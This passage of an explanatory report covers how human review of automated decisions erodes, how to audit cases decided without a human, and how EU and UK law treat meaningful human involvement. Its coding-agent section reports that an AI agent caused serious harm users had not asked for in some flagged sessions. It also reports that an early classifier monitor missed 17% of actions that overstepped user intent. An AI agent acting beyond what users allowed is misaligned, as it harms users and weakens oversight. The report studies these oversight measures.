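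Even companies that try to measure errors can get misleading results. To estimate how common a type of harmful content is, Meta has people label a sample of posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because the company had changed how it trained and organised its reviewers. The posts themselves may not have changed. An organisation that compares error rates before and after letting the machine decide more cases has to keep its labelling standards the same, or it may mistake a change in labelling for a change in the machine's accuracy.

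### Coding agents

Users of coding agents can themselves reduce how much they review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Each action is a case and the user is the reviewer, so coverage is the share of actions that run without the user reviewing them.

People approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's research on agent autonomy, new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may be adjusting the settings to match a preference they already had. People who had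 bad experiences may also have stopped using the tool before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the rise look steeper than it is for any one person.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger signs of creep. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users did this to avoid interruptions, and nothing suggests they had measured how often Claude's commands were dangerous.

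The prompts that remained were a weak check. Users approved 97% of them. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

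Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a model that checks actions of risky types and blocks those it judges dangerous. It blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that it let through. Using both checks would therefore have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

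Users first raised coverage without evidence, and Anthropic then raised it further with some evidence. Both did so partly to reduce interruptions. Anthropic reports that among its business customers' staff, those who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though they may already have been more productive. The safety evidence is fairly strong for the comparison Anthropic made. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer.

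The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

The classifier compares less favorably with a careful human reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

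How carefully people review seems to depend on what they are asked. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan gives them more to disagree with, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that people still pay attention when the decision seems worth their time. Anthropic's experiment compared people who saw every prompt with a classifier that decided alone. It didn't test people who saw only the few commands the classifier was uncertain about.

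## Checking the cases decided without a human

An organisation has to have people check some of the automatically decided cases to find out how often the system gets them wrong. The simplest way is to check an audit sample, a random selection of those cases.

### How many cases to audit

In the five-band example at 70% coverage, the machine decides 7,000 cases and gets 65 wrong, or 0.93%. Suppose a manager wants to notice if this rate rises to 2.18%, which would mean about 153 errors. The manager accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the usual approximation for the sample size is

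n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 500 cases.

The manager would investigate if auditors found nine or more errors in 500 cases. At the old error rate, auditors would expect four or five errors and would find nine or more just under 5% of the time. At the new rate, they would expect 11 and would find nine or more about 76% of the time. Because errors come in whole numbers, the approximation is slightly off, and reaching an 80% chance takes about 575 cases.

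Detecting smaller changes in the error rate requires much larger audits. Detecting a doubling takes about 850 cases, while detecting a 50% increase takes about 3,000.

At £5 a review, auditing 500 cases costs £2,500. If the 10,000 cases are a month's work, the organisation could save money by auditing only 1% of the automatic decisions, or 70 a month. But it would then take seven months to audit 500, and if the error rate had risen at the start, the machine would have made about 600 extra errors by then.

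The auditors also make mistakes. On the earlier estimate, they would disagree with the machine on about 172 of the 7,000 cases in bands A and B. An organisation that counted every disagreement as a machine error would therefore put the error rate at about 2.5% and raise the alarm when nothing had changed. An audit of 500 cases would produce only about 12 disagreements, which a second expert should settle. Auditors should give their own answer before they see the machine's. Even then, the audit will miss any mistake that the machine and the auditor both make.

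An audit of this size gives little information about small groups. In the earlier example of a group with 250 cases in band A and 15 errors, a sample of 500 would contain about 18 of the group's cases and one of its errors. To measure the error rate in a small group, the organisation has to draw a separate sample from that group.

### Rare harms

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An audit that finds no errors in 3,000 cases is therefore still consistent with an error rate of 0.1%. An insurer that automatically settles a million claims a year could pass that audit and make 1,000 mistakes a year.

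A random audit can find no errors even when the software is missing cancers. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,800 mammograms that the software had tagged normal. A random audit of 3,000 of those mammograms would have contained none of the known cancers about 60% of the time. For harms this rare, a hospital has to rely mainly on later diagnoses or on very large studies like PRAIM.

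### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Errors are more common near the threshold, so auditors will find more of them if they concentrate there. A purely random sample of 500 would include about 357 cases from band A and 143 from band B, with four or five errors in total. If the sample instead has 200 cases from band A and 300 from band B, the auditors can expect one error in A and six in B.

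Seven errors in 500 is 1.4%, which overstates the true rate because the sample contains too many cases from band B. To correct this, the organisation divides each error by the chance that its case had of entering the sample. In band A that chance was 200 in 5,000, so one error stands for 25. In band B it was 300 in 2,000, so each error stands for about 6.7. The estimated total is 25 + 40 = 65 errors, which is right. In general,

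estimated error rate = (1/N) · Σ (eᵢ / πᵢ),

where N is the number of automatically decided cases, the sum runs over the audited cases, eᵢ is 1 if the machine got case i wrong and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that case i had of selection.

In this example, the weighting reduces the standard error of the estimated overall rate only from 0.43 to 0.42 percentage points. Its main benefit is a better measurement of band B, which matters if the organisation is thinking of moving the threshold.

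The drawback of the weighted sample is a weaker check on the machine's most confident answers. Suppose a new type of fraud adds 88 errors, all in band A. A random sample of 500 would include about six of them, and the weighted sample three or four. If the organisation audited nothing from band A, it would find none, and no weighting could correct the estimate because those cases had no chance of selection.

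### Putting audit cases in the ordinary queue

The organisation can give audit cases to a separate team or mix them into the reviewers' normal work. Mixing them in also gives reviewers back some of the easy cases that deferral removed. With 500 audit cases and 3,000 deferred ones, one in seven of the reviewers' cases would come from bands A and B, compared with seven in ten of all cases.

Adding a random sample of cleared cases to the human queue would lower prevalence there only modestly at any practical audit size. In the American mammograms studied by Bernstein and colleagues, cancer prevalence was 0.76% overall and 2.2% in the radiologists' queue when software cleared three-quarters of the exams. If the hospital returned a random tenth of the cleared exams to the queue, prevalence there would fall only to about 1.8%, and the radiologists would have 29% more exams to read.

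In Evans and colleagues' experiment, none of the radiologists reported noticing the 100 extra mammograms, which suggests that a hospital can add cases without disturbing them. But half of those mammograms showed cancer, so the experiment doesn't show that adding normal cases would keep a radiologist's judgement steady. The randomised comparison of deferred and mixed queues suggested earlier would also test this.

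Mixing audit cases with deferred ones also causes a problem if every deferred case carries a notice that the machine was unsure. Reviewers can recognise the audit cases by the missing notice and may take less care over them. The notice would be false on audit cases, so it would be more honest to leave it off every case and tell reviewers that the queue contains some random checks. The organisation would then lose any benefit the notice brings.

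### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

An audit estimates how often the machine is wrong. An organisation may also want to know how much sending a case to a person changes the outcome. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two possible outcomes, one if the machine decides and one if a person does, and the effect of deferral is the difference between them.

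When engineers can run the model on the deferred cases, they can measure how much people help there by subtracting the machine's accuracy from the human's. In the five-band example at 70% coverage, people make 335 errors on the 3,000 deferred cases and the machine would make 520, so deferral raises accuracy on them by 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy over all 10,000 cases rises by only 1.85 points, because most cases never reach a person. Researchers usually report the overall gain, which depends on the deferral rate as well as on how much people help.

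Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on five datasets. With the most accurate method for each dataset, the benefit per deferred case generally grew as the system decided more cases itself and deferred only those where people helped most. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the benefit was 1.9 points when people decided every case and 26.5 points when the system decided 90% of them. For offensive tweets, it rose from 1.9 to 29.5 points.

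On a set of galaxy images, people were less accurate than the machine, and deferral did harm at coverage below 70%. At 80% and 90% coverage, the estimated gains were 6.8 and 9.6 points, but neither was statistically significant after a strict correction for the hundreds of tests in the paper. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation there, but the data are also compatible with a useful gain.

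A similar difficulty arose with chest X-rays, where deferral raised accuracy by up to 26.2 points for male patients and by smaller, statistically insignificant amounts for female patients. The paper concludes that deferral benefits men but not women, but a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't establish that the groups differ. A hospital would need to test the difference directly.

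Sometimes engineers have only one answer per case. A vendor might refuse to show outside auditors the model's answers on deferred cases. Or a hospital might use software for cases that doctors used to decide, and want to know what the doctors would have decided. In these situations, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it.

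The analyst ranks the cases by the score that determines whether the machine or a human decides them. The analyst then fits one line to the machine's accuracy on its side of the threshold and another to human accuracy on the other side, giving the most weight to the cases closest to the threshold. The gap between the two lines at the threshold is the estimated effect on accuracy of deferring a case there to a human.

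If the threshold maximises accuracy, the gap should be close to zero. A positive gap means people would do better than the machine on the next cases it keeps, so coverage should fall, while a negative gap means it should rise. On artificial data, the gap was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and +48.5 points at 60%. It was indistinguishable from zero at 40% and 50%, the range where the system was most accurate.

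Most of the gaps on real data were not statistically significant, because the test sets were small and people and machines tend to be about equally accurate near a sensible threshold. The same would happen in the five-band example. A simple comparison would need about 2,000 cases on each side of a threshold to detect a difference as small as the one in band C, where people and the machine have error rates of 6% and 8%. The analyst would also need the right answers for those cases, and in a working system nobody has them for the machine's side unless auditors supply them.

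The method assumes that neither human nor machine accuracy would change abruptly at the threshold. Analysts can find evidence against this assumption but can't prove it true. The method also assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect how accurately people judge another. This conflicts with the evidence that tiredness and case mix can change people's judgement. If a long queue made reviewers less accurate on every case, the gap would reflect their accuracy under that queue and wouldn't predict their accuracy under a shorter one. Palomba and colleagues leave the effect of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

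The result applies only to cases at the threshold. In the five-band example, the errors in band A could double from 25 to 50 without changing the gap between bands B and C. No reviewer has read a case from band A, so the analyst could estimate human accuracy there only by extending the fitted line far beyond the data.

Random assignment doesn't have this limit. Palomba and colleagues call it the gold standard for measuring effects, but consider a random deferral policy impractical. An audit sample applies such a policy on a small scale, because it sends some confident cases to people at random. If the auditors judge them without seeing the machine's answer, the organisation can compare people with the machine in every band of confidence.

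### Appeals and later outcomes

Appeals take little work to collect because the people affected look for the mistakes themselves. If 400 people appeal and reviewers change 100 of the decisions, the machine probably made at least 100 mistakes. The organisation can't turn this into an error rate, because it doesn't know how many people had a good reason to appeal and didn't. Appeals may fall because decisions have improved or because the form has become harder to find. Successful appeals are more useful for finding other mistakes. If several come from customers of the same bank, the organisation can audit other cases involving that bank's customers.

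Later outcomes, such as a cancer diagnosis or a disputed payment, can reveal mistakes that no human reviewer would have spotted. But they may arrive after the software has changed, so the organisation should store the model version, score and threshold with every decision. Without these records, it can't tell whether a mistake came from the current system or one it has already replaced.

### Planted cases and live human accuracy

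An organisation can test the whole process by planting cases with known answers in the normal stream. It can then check whether the machine decides each case or defers it, and whether the reviewer gets the deferred ones right. A separate exam for reviewers would be easier to run, but they may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

The organisation has to make sure nobody acts on a planted case, for example by calling a nonexistent patient back to hospital. It also has to keep planted cases out of the model's training data and replace them before reviewers recognise them. Planted cases don't reveal new problems well, because someone has to know about a type of fraud before planting an example of it. Planting old scans also can't test how well the model performs on images from a new scanner.

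Planting enough positive cases to measure a person's miss rate can change how that person judges. If a radiologist misses about 30% of cancers, it takes about 80 planted cancers to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. Suppose the radiologist reads 5,000 triaged mammograms a year, of which 2.2%, or 110, show cancer. Adding 80 more would raise prevalence to 3.7%, and the radiologist might miss fewer cancers because cancer had become more common. The hospital could avoid this by planting normal cases too, but the radiologist would then have many more mammograms to read.

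To measure reviewers' accuracy on ordinary deferred cases, the organisation can have a second expert judge a random sample without seeing the first answer. This gives figures from the working queue to replace the old estimates, which came from people who saw a different mix of cases. If people's error rate in band C rose from 6% to 9%, the machine should decide those cases again. Detecting that rise, with the same false-alarm and miss rates as the machine audit, would take about 440 cases from band C alone.

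### Rules for moving the threshold

Measurements protect people only if someone acts on them. An organisation can decide in advance to lower coverage if an audit of 500 cases finds nine or more errors and an investigation confirms the rise. To follow this rule, it needs enough trained staff to take the extra cases.

A coverage cap, like the FDA's 25% limit on the slides that AutoPap could clear, limits the share of cases that the machine decides alone. It guards against cost pressure and software updates that raise every score. But the cap is a ceiling, and managers who treat it as a target can raise the error rate. Suppose the cap is 70% and 2,000 cases move from band A to band C. At the old threshold, the machine would decide 5,000 cases and make 55 errors, a rate of 1.1%. Lowering the threshold to restore 70% coverage would result in 215 errors in 7,000 cases, or 3.1%.

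Each rise in coverage also needs a fresh accuracy check, which is cheapest while people are still reading the cases that would move to the machine. To decide whether the machine should take band C, the organisation can run the model on the 1,500 cases that reviewers have already answered without its help. Experts then need to settle only the roughly 196 cases where the model and the reviewers disagree, which is enough to show that people are still better. Once the machine takes over the band, reviewers stop answering those cases, and the organisation has to pay for an audit to get human answers.

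The same check works for a new version of the model. Engineers can run the new version alongside the old one, without using its decisions, and have people examine the cases that would cross the threshold in either direction.

### GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts individual decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. This covers refusing a loan but not labelling a photograph of an empty savannah. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest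 the decision.

The main ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued in effect that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

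An automatically decided case with a significant effect therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The ruling could also apply to deferred cases if reviewers can see the machine's answer and almost always follow it. This is an inference, because the ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another. A high rate of agreement alone shouldn't settle whether the ruling applies, because people and the machine would agree on 87% of band C even if they worked separately. The organisation would have better evidence that reviewers make real decisions if they recorded their own answers before seeing the machine's.

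The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that talks with the Parliament would follow. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, but it requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications.

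These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and marking exams. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and most of the standards are still in development.

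### The UK's 2025 changes

Britain has moved further from the original GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, reach a human who can intervene, and contest the result.

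Significant decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, still can't be solely automated unless the person explicitly consents, or unless a contract or law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. A British hospital that let software clear mammograms without a human reader would probably have to meet one of these conditions, because the regulator says decisions about access to medical treatment can be significant.

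The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from the UK's data protection regulator, treats human involvement as meaningful only if the person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Designing the system doesn't count, nor do occasional spot checks, which leave some decisions unchecked.

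ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from human intervention, which happens on request after an automated decision. A right of appeal is therefore a safeguard for automated decisions and doesn't make them human ones.

The ICO has already applied this reasoning to a process similar to deferral. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject them and read other applications in the same process. Most of the employers it examined had thought they were using the tools only to support human decisions.

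This guidance is a draft. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the draft will inform a statutory code of practice, and on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed both the guidance and the code as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations that define what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

### Does a reviewer of deferred cases oversee the rest?

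On one reading, having people decide the uncertain cases does not amount to human review of the rest. A loan applicant whom the system refuses with 99% confidence gets no benefit from a person's careful consideration of someone else's application. Data protection law concerns the decision about that applicant, and the ICO's position is that human involvement must cover every candidate. If people decide 30% of the cases, an organisation that describes its whole process as "human-reviewed" would be wrong about the other 70%.

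The other reading is that people can oversee a system without reading every case, as a factory inspector oversees a production line by testing samples. Article 14 fits this reading better because it requires that people be able to monitor the system and intervene. The British Act also has a looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision isn't entirely automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An intelligence agency might argue that staff who can open a closed case have that opportunity. A company or hospital under the ordinary rules can't rely on that test.

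Both readings can be right about the same system, because the two laws set different requirements. The case-by-case reading fits data protection law better, and the system-wide reading fits the AI Act better. But even under the AI Act, a reviewer who sees only deferred cases is poorly placed to oversee the rest, because they can't detect anomalies in cases they never see and usually can't change the threshold. Someone who receives the audit results and has the authority to lower coverage or stop the system has a much better claim to be overseeing it, even though every case that no human reads is still an automated decision.
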